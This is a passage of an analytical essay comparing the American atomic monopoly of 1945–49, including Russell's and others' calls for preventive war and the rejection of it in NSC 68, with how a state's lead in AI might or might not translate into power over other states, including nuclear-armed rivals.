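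The philosopher Bertrand Russell was the best-known advocate of an ultimatum. On 1 September 1945 he wrote to a friend that the world could be saved only by an American war on Russia within two years that would "establish a world empire by means of the atomic bomb". But he added that he would not dream of advocating it. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, quotes the letter as evidence that Russell never supported an unconditional attack.

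By October Russell was proposing that the Soviet Union be pressured to join an international confederation, in a magazine article quoted by Blitz in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*. If the Soviets still refused after time to consider, Russell argued, war would be justified and a pretext "would not be difficult to find". He wanted them to give up their right to arm and make war, though they could keep their socialist system.

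Russell at first expected the threat of war to be enough. In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society that he was "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce". He grew less hopeful in 1948, after communists seized power in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union kept rejecting the Baruch Plan. In May he told Walter Marseille, an American correspondent, that he did not think the Russians would yield without war, but he still endorsed the threat. That November he told an audience at Westminster School in London that if Soviet aggression continued, the West could fight before the Soviets had the bomb, fight after they had it, or submit. He preferred the first. Newspapers reported this as a call for immediate war, which he denied.

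Scholars still disagree about how to describe Russell's position. Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, says that Russell called for preventive war. Blitz thinks he proposed a conditional threat meant to prevent war. Russell's own statements support both readings. In 1953 he called reports that he had supported preventive atomic war slanderous, but in 1959, according to The Spectator (1996), he told a BBC interviewer that it was "entirely true" that he had advocated one, and that he did not repent of it.

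The third premise depends less on the label than on Russell's guess about how Stalin would respond. The expected harm of a sincere ultimatum is the harm of a war multiplied by the chance of refusal. If the Soviet Union had an 80 per cent chance of giving way, the ultimatum carried a fifth of the expected harm of a war, compared with four-fifths if the chance was 20 per cent. Stalin had refused much smaller demands over Romania, so Russell's pessimism in 1948 was probably more accurate than his earlier optimism.

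Russell also knew what a war would do to Western Europe. An October 1947 newspaper report, *Western Europe Faces Grim Destruction if War Comes*, described a lecture in Amsterdam in which he imagined a war after the Soviets had built up a store of atomic bombs. Soviet troops would occupy Western Europe, and the Americans would bomb it. The same could have happened in a war before the Soviets had the bomb, because the Red Army did not need atomic weapons to occupy Western Europe and the Americans already had them.

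### Von Neumann, the officers and the officials

The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the bomb, wanted to attack without an ultimatum. "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" he reportedly said. The remark is undated and comes from an article in Life magazine, so it cannot show that he held this view during the monopoly.

One reader of *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* argued that von Neumann was right if a later nuclear war was 90 per cent likely and the world was merely lucky, but badly wrong if mutual fear was always going to keep the peace. This argument leaves out the chance that a preventive war would fail to prevent a later one. Suppose, for illustration, that an early war would kill 20 million people and a later one 200 million. If the early war were certain to prevent the later one, it would save lives on average as long as the later one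 was more than 10 per cent likely. If it had only a one-in-four chance of doing so, the later war would have to be more than 40 per cent likely. People who agreed about the Soviet danger could therefore disagree about attacking if they differed on whether an early war would prevent a later one.

The military advocates mostly wrote in secret. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes the report of a board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini. In December 1947 the board concluded that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defence, and that the United States should be ready to use them before an enemy could seriously damage it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider the change, and bracketed the relevant paragraphs when they sent him the report. Admiral Ralph Ofstie, a senior member of the board, went further in a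 secret memorandum of April 1948, strongly advocating a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons.

The best-known public calls for preventive war by American officials came after the Soviet test of August 1949. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said that the United States should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the head of the Air Force removed him from his post. In Britain, Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, had argued in October 1948 that the West was more likely to get a settlement without bloodshed if it made its demands before the Soviets had the bomb. *Historical Trends on Preemption* groups him with Russell as a proponent of the logic of preventive war.

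Historians disagree about how close calls for preventive war came to shaping American policy. Marc Trachtenberg's study *A "Wasting Asset"* takes its title from the idea that the American nuclear advantage was losing value every year. According to a review roundtable published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a network of diplomatic historians, he thinks the impulse toward preventive war was much stronger than many scholars believe. An article republished by Bunk (2017), a website about American history, says instead that the leading figures in Cold War foreign policy considered preventive war fundamentally un-American. Bernard Brodie, who lived through the debate, remembered the supporters of preventive war before 1950 as "a very small but earnest minority".

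Trachtenberg's study covers 1949 to 1954, so most of his evidence concerns the period after the monopoly ended. Interest in preventive war grew late because people want such a war when they expect a rival to become dangerous soon. In 1946, when a Soviet bomb seemed many years away, few Americans saw a need to hurry. By the time more of them did, the Soviet Union either had a bomb or was close to one.

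### The official refusal

President Truman clearly rejected preventive war in his memoirs, writing that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." But he published them years later, and Gentile thinks he projected the later idea of deterrence back onto a period when his planners were preparing to win a war. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* is better evidence because it was a secret paper written for Truman. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"* dates it to 7 April 1950 and names Paul Nitze, a State Department official, as its author. By then the United States had lost its nuclear monopoly but still had far more bombs than the Soviet Union.

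Nitze compared four courses: carrying on as before, withdrawing to the Western Hemisphere, going to war, and rapidly building up the strength of the United States and its allies. He recommended the build-up. Some supporters of war argued that free countries would mobilise enough resources against the Soviet Union only under the pressure of a war, and Nitze conceded that this was a powerful argument in the light of history.

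His first objection was that an attack would probably not work. The United States could deliver a powerful atomic blow, but he did not expect this to make the Soviet government capitulate. The Harmon report had reached the same conclusion a year earlier. Soviet forces could still dominate most or all of Eurasia, and the long war that followed would cripple Western Europe.

Nitze's second objection would have applied even to a war the United States could win. A surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans", and the sense of responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". Even more people abroad would doubt that the war was just, so the victors would struggle to build a stable international order. Nitze wrote that these considerations ruled out an attack unless the Soviet Union had already launched one or was about to.

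*NSC 68* also covers the ultimatum in a single sentence, where Nitze wrote that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use" of its atomic advantage to force a settlement on the Soviets. He stated this as a fact about American policy without explaining it.

The refusal was more about methods than aims. Nitze was not willing to start an atomic war to change how other countries were governed, but he wanted friendly governments, free of Soviet control, in the Soviet Union and the countries it dominated. He proposed covert operations to stir up unrest and revolt in selected satellites.

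### Which reasons were inability and which were unwillingness

Nitze doubted that the United States could win by bombing or manage the occupation that would follow. He considered a surprise attack that Americans might launch after years of isolation, and thought that even if it succeeded, they would face "appalling tasks" in restoring order, with little chance of completing them.

The allies limited both what the United States could do and what it was willing to do. American bombers needed British bases, so the United States could not easily have attacked without British consent. It was also unwilling to sacrifice France or the Netherlands to Soviet occupation, though it could have done so. Nitze recognised that total war would at first mean Soviet occupation for Western Europe, and he worried that frightened allies would seek a separate arrangement with Moscow.

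Americans were tired of war and wanted their soldiers home, so the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million by the middle of 1947. This left the country unable to fight another war as well as unwilling, because a president who decided on war in 1948 could not have rebuilt the forces quickly.

The moral objection is the clearest case of unwillingness, and officials did not invent it afterwards. According to the diary of David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, Truman said in July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Truman had used it twice and did not promise never to use it again, but the remark shows that he disliked the weapon in private as well as in public.

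### Ten times the bombs, or different leaders

Officials had several reasons for restraint, so it is hard to tell whether any one of them would have been enough on its own. One way to find out is to ask whether the same leaders would have attacked if they had ten times as many bombs, and whether different leaders would have attacked with the bombs the United States had.

A leader who weighs a war in this way attacks if

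w × B > C + m

where w is the chance that the war achieves its aim, B is the value of that aim, C is the expected loss in lives, allies and money, and m is the leader's own reluctance to kill on that scale. Suppose B is 100, and compare a leader with scruples, for whom m is 20, with one who has none. The figures in the table are invented.

| Arsenal | w | C | Net gain without scruples | Net gain with scruples |
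|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.2 | 60 | −40 | −60 |
| Ten times larger | 0.6 | 50 | +10 | −10 |

Restraint is evidence that a leader has scruples only if a leader without them would have attacked. With the arsenal the United States actually had, both kinds of leader would have held back, so an outsider could not tell which kind was in office. Restraint would have been evidence of scruples with the larger hypothetical arsenal, because a leader without them would have used it to attack.

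The table also shows that willingness depends partly on capability. Both leaders are closer to attacking when they have more bombs, because the war is more likely to succeed and to bring fewer losses. Stalin could make the same calculation, so a small arsenal weakened an American threat in two ways. It could do less damage, and it gave him more reason to doubt that the Americans would go through with a war they expected to go badly.

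By the Department of Energy's count, the American nuclear stockpile reached 1,703 weapons in 1954, ten times the figure for 1949. That year a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a real menace. President Eisenhower had wondered in 1953 whether his duty to future generations might require him to start a war at the best moment. But his government formally rejected preventive war at the end of 1954.

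This suggests that more bombs alone would not have led to an attack, but the comparison is imperfect because by 1954 the Soviets had bombs of their own and could have used them on Western Europe. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) concludes that no American president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war believed the United States could control escalation, or could do so safely. If that is right, presidents had a practical reason for restraint throughout, and nobody knows what they would have done with an advantage they considered safe.

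The second comparison gives a different result. Ofstie, an American officer with access to secret information, wanted a preventive war in April 1948, when the United States had about fifty bombs. A president who agreed with him might well have attacked, so Truman's refusal to start a war was a real choice. But it is easier to advocate a war than to order one. Churchill returned to office in 1951, when the monopoly was over and Britain was within range of Soviet bombers, and he spent his last years as prime minister pressing for a summit with the Soviets.

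Dustin uses the comparison with Rome and the Mongols to ask what a conqueror would have done with the same bombs. Putting a conqueror in charge of the bombs changes more than the leader's character. If Stalin had held the monopoly, he would also have had dozens of divisions in Eastern Europe, facing Western countries that had sent most of their soldiers home. The same fifty bombs would have been more useful to him because his army could occupy the countries he threatened.

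These comparisons support only part of the third premise. The United States could have started an atomic war in 1948 and chose not to. But it did not necessarily give up a chance to rule the Soviet Union, because the people who refused to attack also believed that an attack would not give them control.

### The nuclear taboo

Some scholars think moral restraint grew into a rule that governments feel bound by. Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that Americans came to regard using nuclear weapons as something civilised countries do not do. She thinks this helps explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons even against opponents that could not retaliate in kind, such as North Vietnam.

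According to Tannenwald, the taboo against using nuclear weapons did not exist in 1945 and developed over the following decades, so it explains little about American restraint during the monopoly. In a poll late that year, about 23 per cent of Americans said their country should have dropped many more atomic bombs before Japan had a chance to surrender. *Containing the Atom*, a student article about Nitze, argues that he and other officials deliberately built a tradition of not using the bomb between 1945 and 1950. Yet Gentile shows that American war plans of those years relied on early atomic attacks. In 1947 one of the chief planners wrote that the United States "must count on the use of atomic weapons" in another war. Officials resisted starting such a war, but most expected to use the bomb if one began.

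Survey experiments have cast doubt on how strong the taboo is even now. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear bomb. They told everyone that the two strikes would kill about the same number of civilians, but varied the chance that the conventional strike would succeed. When both strikes had a 90 per cent chance of destroying the laboratory, about a fifth preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 per cent, about half did.

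Sagan and Valentino gave Americans a harsher choice in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). They described a hypothetical war in which Iran had sunk an American ship and an American invasion had stalled. The United States could march on Tehran and lose an estimated 20,000 more soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. When told the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, about 56 per cent of the Americans surveyed preferred it to the invasion. When told it would kill two million, about 48 per cent still did, and nearly 60 per cent said they would approve if the president ordered it.

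Later work has qualified these results without overturning them. In *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran similar experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, and found that Americans were not unusual in their willingness to support nuclear strikes. In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the part of the Iran experiment that involved conventional bombing of civilians. They found that many people thought such attacks were wrong and support fell when the survey prompted them to think about ethics or law.

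The survey experiments from the 2010s count against the idea that Americans have an unusual aversion to mass killing that would restrain any government they elected. They also support the point about capability, because respondents became much more willing to use the bomb when the alternative was less likely to work. But respondents did not have to live with the decision, and their answers cannot show what Truman thought in 1948.

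### Rebuilding Europe and Japan

Dustin's other evidence for American virtue is that the United States rebuilt the countries it had defeated. By Nitze's figures, it spent about 2 per cent of its $255 billion national product on foreign assistance in 1949. That was roughly $5 billion, a third of what it spent on its armed forces.

Officials said openly what they expected in return. Nitze praised the recovery programme in Western Europe as a major factor in checking "the dry rot of Communism". He wanted separate agreements with West Germany and Japan that would enlist their "energies and resources" on the Western side.

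The timing also points to self-interest. The first American orders for the occupation of Germany barred commanders from taking steps towards the country's economic recovery, and they stayed in force until July 1947. The Americans made recovery a priority in Japan only from about 1948. If generosity had been the main motive, the rebuilding should have begun in 1945, when the need was greatest, but it began in earnest when Washington decided that it needed strong partners against Moscow.

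But self-interest alone does not explain the form the policy took. The Soviet Union also wanted security and influence, and it removed factories from its zone of Germany. The Americans thought they would be safer among prosperous countries that could trade with them and were free to vote against them. They were still pursuing their own interests, but their policy left other people far better off.

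The American occupations of Japan and western Germany are better evidence of restraint than the decision not to attack the Soviet Union. In both places the Americans had the power to rule and used it to write laws and purge officials, but they then gave most of it up. West Germany had an elected government by 1949 and Japan regained its sovereignty in 1952, although American troops stayed in both. That power had come mainly from defeating and occupying these countries rather than from the atomic bomb, which did not yet exist when Germany surrendered.

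## How a lead in AI could become power over other states

Dustin's fourth premise is that a lead in AI would give its holder at least as much power as the nuclear monopoly gave the United States. Matching that power would not be enough to rule other states, since Stalin kept Eastern Europe despite the monopoly. The writers who take the premise most seriously expect AI to let its holder defeat other states with little loss, or take and hold what they have, which the bomb could not do.

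### What the leader would gain

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of power a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014). KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarised his definition as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that what counts as sufficient depends on what everyone else has, so technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might be too weak today.

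Bostrom thought AI might produce such an advantage because progress could accelerate sharply as AI neared superintelligence. A project slightly behind the leader could then still have much weaker AI when the leader got there. Paul Christiano, in a dissent published with KatjaGrace's summary, replied that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate. He estimated that to outcompete the rest of the world, a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive, doing the equivalent of $10 trillion of ordinary work. AI budgets have grown since, and a project spending $100 billion would need only a hundredfold increase in productivity to reach the same total.

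Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest version of the claim in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give its owners "complete dominance". In his view, a lead of a couple of years would be enough, and a few months could plausibly be enough if AI were improving very quickly. He thinks the leader could probably destroy even a rival's nuclear forces.

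In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two kinds of advantage that Aschenbrenner treats as one. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue adversaries in many ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear those weapons, and its rivals' fate would depend on what it wanted. Only a strategic monopoly is a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

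Dario Amodei's version is more about protection. In his January 2026 essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses" with perhaps 50 million people appearing somewhere in about 2027. According to Fortune (2026), he thinks this may be the most serious threat to national security in a century. In an earlier essay, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), he hopes that democracies will turn better AI into a lasting advantage and live in an "eternal 1991". That falls well short of world domination, because although the United States was far stronger than any other country in 1991, Russia and China still had their own governments and nuclear weapons.

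All these versions assume that people stay in control of the AI and that somebody can direct it as a single force. KatjaGrace points out that AI could outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, if many parties controlled the copies.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with a monopoly on superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Readers of KatjaGrace's summary had already argued over that example. One thought it showed that a few hundred men with better technology could conquer millions. Others replied that European diseases had contributed greatly to the conquest and that many local people had joined the Spanish. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI could recruit human allies too. He may be right, but then the outcome would depend on how many people were willing to help, as it did in Mexico, and not on technology alone.

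### The Gulf War as a measure of a lead

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead matters in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had had plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had about as many troops and tanks as Iraq, or fewer, yet it won the ground war in 100 hours. Situational Awareness puts the coalition's losses at 292 dead and 31 tanks, and Iraq's at 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a 20-to-30-year lead in technologies that Iraqi engineers could have understood, such as guided bombs, sensors, tank sights and early stealth aircraft.

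He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be worth as much, because AI might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. If the leader's research runs at *a* times the normal speed for *T* years while its rival's runs at the normal speed, the leader ends up (*a* − 1) × *T* years of ordinary progress ahead.

| Lead in AI | Gap at twice the normal speed | Gap at ten times the normal speed |
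|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | 9 years |
| 2 years | 2 years | 18 years |
| 3 years | 3 years | 27 years |

If research runs at ten times its normal speed, a lead of two to three years roughly reproduces the gap between the coalition and Iraq. At twice the normal speed, the same lead produces a much smaller gap. A one-year lead would match the coalition's lead over Iraq only if research ran more than twenty times faster than normal.

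The comparison also leaves out some of what made the victory possible. The coalition bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground attack. Its weapons were also already in service with trained crews, and a design that existed only in a laboratory would not have helped.

Unlike Iraq, China and Russia also have nuclear weapons and the industrial and scientific base to respond. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed a chapter to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that a state able to destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade however good the attacker's drones are. Aschenbrenner himself expects China to compete, since it can make fairly advanced chips and in a decade added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has.

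Even against Iraq, the lead produced a military victory but much less political control. Saddam Hussein ignored the ultimatum before the war and stayed in power for twelve years after losing it.

### Whether AI is already speeding up research

The value of a short lead depends on how much AI accelerates research, which people could begin to measure by 2026. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. But his company, Anthropic, reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI.

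These statements are compatible, because writing code is only part of research. Suppose it takes 40 of every 100 hours, and AI does it ten times faster. The work then takes 60 + 4 = 64 hours, so research runs about 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the rest would still take 60 hours, and research would run only about 1.7 times as fast. To reach the tenfold speed that the Gulf War comparison requires, AI would have to take over nearly all the rest too, including choosing experiments, judging the results and finding ways to use fewer slow training runs.

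The dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues call it, holds that AI will eventually do most AI research itself, that each improvement will help produce the next, and that any gap between the leader and its rivals can only grow. Whether this happens depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. If the first doubling of AI ability took a year and each later one took 20 per cent less time than the one before, there would be unlimited doublings within five years. But progress would slow if each doubling took 20 per cent longer because the easy discoveries had already been made, even though AI was doing more and more of the work.

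Physical limits would interrupt the first series at some point. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson lists several, including chip factories, the lithography machines they need, electricity and skilled electricians. He also includes the ability of capital markets to finance up to $9 trillion of investment in five years. Amadori and colleagues report the counterargument that AI could ease such shortages by designing better chips and speeding up their production. That is possible, but it would still require building the factories.

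Anthropic's finding applies to September 2026 and does not rule out a much larger acceleration later. But it means that anyone who expects a lead of a year or two to be worth decades is forecasting a change in the pace of research that had not happened by then.

### Faster military research

The most general way a lead in AI could give a state power over others is through new weapons. The leading state's AI would have to produce a useful idea, its engineers test it, its factories make the weapon, and its armed forces learn to use it, all before rivals caught up or found a defence.

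AI is most likely to help by generating ideas. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos National Laboratory consider problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as breaking codes, designing explosive charges and detecting submarines. They imagine six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, who together produce one promising idea a year for breaking a code, at a cost of $1.44 million. They think AI could generate and test a thousand candidates for a few hundred dollars. At 30 cents each, the AI's candidates would cost less per success even if each were a million times less likely to work than the mathematicians' idea.

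Generous and colleagues also describe cases in which AI has already beaten expectations. At the rate of improvement between 1994 and 2016, researchers predicting protein shapes would have needed until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold achieved within a few years. Another system identified nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, which would have taken about 160 years at the earlier rate of 2,500 a year.

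Turning a list of compounds into better tank armour would still take a long time, though. Generous and colleagues note that even modest changes to American nuclear warheads typically take a decade, and that the first of a new class of American submarines, begun in 2020, is due in 2031. A state two years ahead in AI could therefore have a better submarine design than its rival without having built any better submarines. The first gains would probably come in software and small drones, which would reach the armed forces much sooner.

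As of November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They did not find this reassuring, because a country that made one would keep it secret.

### Cyber operations

A cyber attack is the fastest route because it needs no new factories. The leader's AI would find flaws in a rival's software, enter its networks and stay hidden until ordered to disable the most important systems. The leader would then exploit the confusion before the rival could repair the damage.

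UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* quotes Amodei's view that a sufficiently powerful AI could compromise any computer system in the world. Hendrycks and colleagues list several possible means of subnuclear dominance, including a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a state's critical infrastructure.

Fearon expects an attack on command and communication systems to do only temporary damage, so the attacker would have to follow up by using physical force or overthrowing the government. Victims can also disconnect their most important systems from outside networks and keep spare means of communication. If both sides had capable AI, neither could be sure that its own systems would work in a war, and Fearon thinks this might make both slightly less willing to start one.

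He takes the one-sided case more seriously. If a state could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling its enemy's, its conventional forces could become much more effective, at least for a while. He does not know whether this is realistic.

### Cheap autonomous weapons

Armed machines might be able to hold a city, which a cyber attack cannot do. The leading state would have to design them, build them in very large numbers, get them to the battlefield and keep them working when the enemy jammed their communications. The machines would then have to take ground and control the people living on it.

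Aschenbrenner imagines billions of drones, some as small as mice, and Amodei warns of swarms of millions or billions. Smaller numbers of drones have already helped both attackers and defenders in wars. Fearon credits them with helping Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helping Ukraine hold off Russia. He guesses that once both sides have advanced AI, it would favour defence, because attackers have to cross open ground and better sensors would make them easier to hit.

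The last step, control over people, matters most for the comparison with the bomb, because a state could use the bomb to destroy a city but not to govern it. Aschenbrenner describes a dictator controlling his own country with millions of police robots and AI systems that check every citizen for dissent. A foreign conqueror would want the same tools, but would have to bring the robots in and maintain them among people who might sabotage them. No one has ever governed a hostile population this way.

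### Faster economic growth

AI might also make one country so rich that it could outbuild all the others. Software would replace office workers, robots would replace manual workers, and robots would then build more robots. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI chips would turn capital into labour, and that a country's power would depend less on its population than on how many chips it had.

Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach tens of per cent a year, and that within a decade the leader's economy would dwarf its rivals'. The size of the lead depends heavily on the growth rate. Suppose two economies start at the same size and one grows at 3 per cent a year. After ten years, the other will be about ten times as large if it grows at 30 per cent a year, but only about twice as large if it grows at 10 per cent. A twofold advantage would not be new, since the United States had a much larger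 economy than the Soviet Union throughout the nuclear monopoly.

Using wealth to make other states obey is harder still. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population. Yet Fearon points out that the United States' immense advantage in wealth and weapons has not noticeably helped it to make North Korea stop developing nuclear weapons. Before 1945, a country that weak would have been almost helpless against a determined great power, unless another great power protected it.

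### Control over access to AI

A state that leads in AI could also coerce others without attacking them. If foreign hospitals, banks and armies came to depend on its AI, the leading state could threaten to cut them off. The threat would work only if they had no good substitute and the leading state could bear the lost business.

This is close to what Truman did to the French in 1945, when he withheld army supplies until they left the Aosta Valley. Like that threat, it would be easy to carry out and easy to reverse. The means may exist soon, if they do not already. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage discusses enforcing safety standards by switching off AI hardware remotely and by giving those who comply early access to new AI. A government could use the same tools to enforce other demands.

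In an essay reprinted by Kritik Bakis as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan, a former American national security adviser, and Tal Feldman discuss how easily rivals could supply a substitute for the leader's AI. If rivals can copy breakthroughs quickly, by stealing them or by training cheaper models to imitate the best ones, competition shifts to whose systems other countries adopt. China could then offer cheap AI to any country the Americans threatened. If copying is hard, the leader would have far more leverage, but Sullivan and Feldman expect such a concentration of power to make other countries uneasy. Each threat would give them another reason to develop their own AI, much as Mao decided that China needed the bomb.

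### Uneven ability, slow armies and untested plans

Much of this depends on AI becoming good at nearly everything. Sullivan and Feldman contrast superintelligence with "bounded and jagged" AI, which excels at some things, such as mathematics, does badly at others, and eventually stops improving for a time. Jagged AI might find many flaws in a rival's software but be unable to judge how the rival's leaders would react to an attack. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, likewise thinks that AI's effect on geopolitics will depend on how the technology develops. AI is improving so fast that its present weaknesses are a poor guide to what it will lack in a few years. But each route from a lead in AI to power over other states has several steps, and one persistent weakness could block it.

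Armed forces also take time to adopt new technology. Generous and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that the American national security agencies could make little use of the most powerful AI for many of their most important needs, because they lacked computers and bought things too slowly. The group also thought Chinese AI companies worked much more closely with the Chinese military. The country with the best AI may therefore not get the most military use out of it. Fearon argues that the largest gains may go to whichever country reorganises its arms industry best. That reorganisation involves thousands of decisions by people who disagree about who should lose money, jobs or authority, and AI cannot end their disagreement.

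A government planning a surprise attack would also struggle to know whether it would work. It couldn't rehearse the simultaneous defeat of another country's armed forces the way an airline can test a new control system for months. A simulation would be only as accurate as its guesses about hidden weapons and how frightened commanders would act. Fearon adds that nobody could predict where a general would attack if the general chose by tossing a coin in private.

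Aschenbrenner accepts that unknown scientific limits and practical frictions could cause delays, but argues that the leader would not need anything miraculous and that armed forces without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed within years. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks AI will make no military difference, but it is weaker on timing. The United States had a working bomb in July 1945 but only about fifty bombs in mid-1948. A similar delay in building weapons would outlast a two-year lead in AI.

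### Whether AI would coerce better than the bomb

According to Sechser and Fuhrmann, compellent threats work best when the state making them can seize the thing in dispute or punish the target without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons do neither well, but AI-based force might do both. Drones could capture a port without destroying it. A cyber attack could shut down a power grid for a day, and the attacker could repeat it the next week or stop when the target complied.

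Threats of smaller punishments can be more effective because they are easier to believe. In the earlier example, a government refused to give up something worth 10 because it saw only a 2 per cent chance of a punishment that would mean a loss of 100. Suppose it instead sees an 80 per cent chance of a cyber attack that would mean a loss of only 15. Its expected loss from refusing is then 12, so it gives in if it trusts the attacker to stop there.

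Trust would be harder to establish, because an intruder that has hidden in a country's networks once may still be there after the country complies. If the government sees a 30 per cent chance of suffering the same attack anyway, its expected loss from complying is 10 + 0.3 × 15 = 14.5, and it refuses again. Aschenbrenner recognises part of this problem. As Amadori and colleagues quote him, he wants the United States to offer China a deal once American victory is certain, with a guarantee of non-interference and a share of the benefits in exchange for limits on dangerous AI. China would then have to trust a country it could no longer resist to honour that guarantee.

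The need for secrecy also makes cyberattacks harder to use for coercion. The Americans could prove they had the bomb by destroying Hiroshima and still be just as able to destroy another city, whereas a state that proved it could enter a rival's networks would show the rival where to look for the flaw. An attacker that hides its identity may escape retaliation and blame, which is useful for sabotage. But to coerce the target, it would have to make a demand and reveal itself at least to the target's leaders, who could then retaliate.

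AI might also allow threats against rulers personally. Aschenbrenner imagines drone swarms that threaten all opposing leaders and officials, and their families, with instant death. A ruler who would accept the loss of several cities might not accept his own death and his family's, and the coercer would not be destroying the country it wanted to control. But a ruler who expected to die would have little reason to hold back any weapon he still had.

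The ability to occupy other countries would make the most difference. Rulers who expect to be conquered anyway will accept a foreign government under a much weaker threat of punishment. In 1945 the United States had no army that could make Soviet leaders expect conquest. Robot soldiers and police, if they worked, could make the rulers of many countries expect it, which no arsenal of atomic bombs could do.

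Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take territory from states without nuclear weapons, and sometimes marginal territory from states that have them, but he thinks nuclear weapons change the contest when more is at stake. The stronger side usually wins a conventional war, whereas a crisis between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can keep bidding after its army has lost, and it will often bid higher if its survival is in question. A state that led in AI could therefore dominate much of the world and still have to bargain with the nine nuclear-armed states, and perhaps with the allies they protect, unless it could disarm those nine first.

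## Whether AI could disarm a nuclear-armed rival

In 1945 no country could have answered an American atomic attack in kind, but the main rivals of a state that leads in AI can already retaliate with nuclear weapons. The lead removes their deterrent only if it enables the state to defeat their second-strike capability.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), writing for the website Lawfare in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think that whether AI could disarm a nuclear-armed rival matters more than who first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They expect that the winner of that race will not rule the world if deterrence survives, but that a state able to disarm the rest could demand tribute or annex territory. They are unsure whether deterrence will survive.

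In a November 2025 interview with Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that deterrence will probably survive. Pimpale (2026) argues in the AI Frontiers article *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a state far enough ahead in AI might be able to carry out a disarming strike by the mid-2030s.

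Missile silos are the easiest part of an arsenal to attack, because they cannot move and satellites can see them. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* cites a secret American study from 1983, which concluded that, under generous assumptions, new and more accurate missiles might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The attacker would also have to find the rival's submarines, track its mobile launchers, disrupt its command and control, and intercept any missiles that survived.

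### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar and almost all other electromagnetic radiation, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound. The oceans are noisy and distort sound, and modern missile submarines are extremely quiet. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

AI could help detect submarines by combining signals that are too faint to be of much use individually. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the earth's magnetic field, and its wake can leave slight traces on the surface that satellite radar sometimes detects. Pimpale proposes also using satellites with lasers, which might detect a submarine as deep as 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow it.

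In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) found no evidence that radar satellites can reliably track a missile submarine moving slowly at great depth. He also doubts that drones with the endurance to follow one will exist within the next decade or two, and drones may reveal their presence when they communicate.

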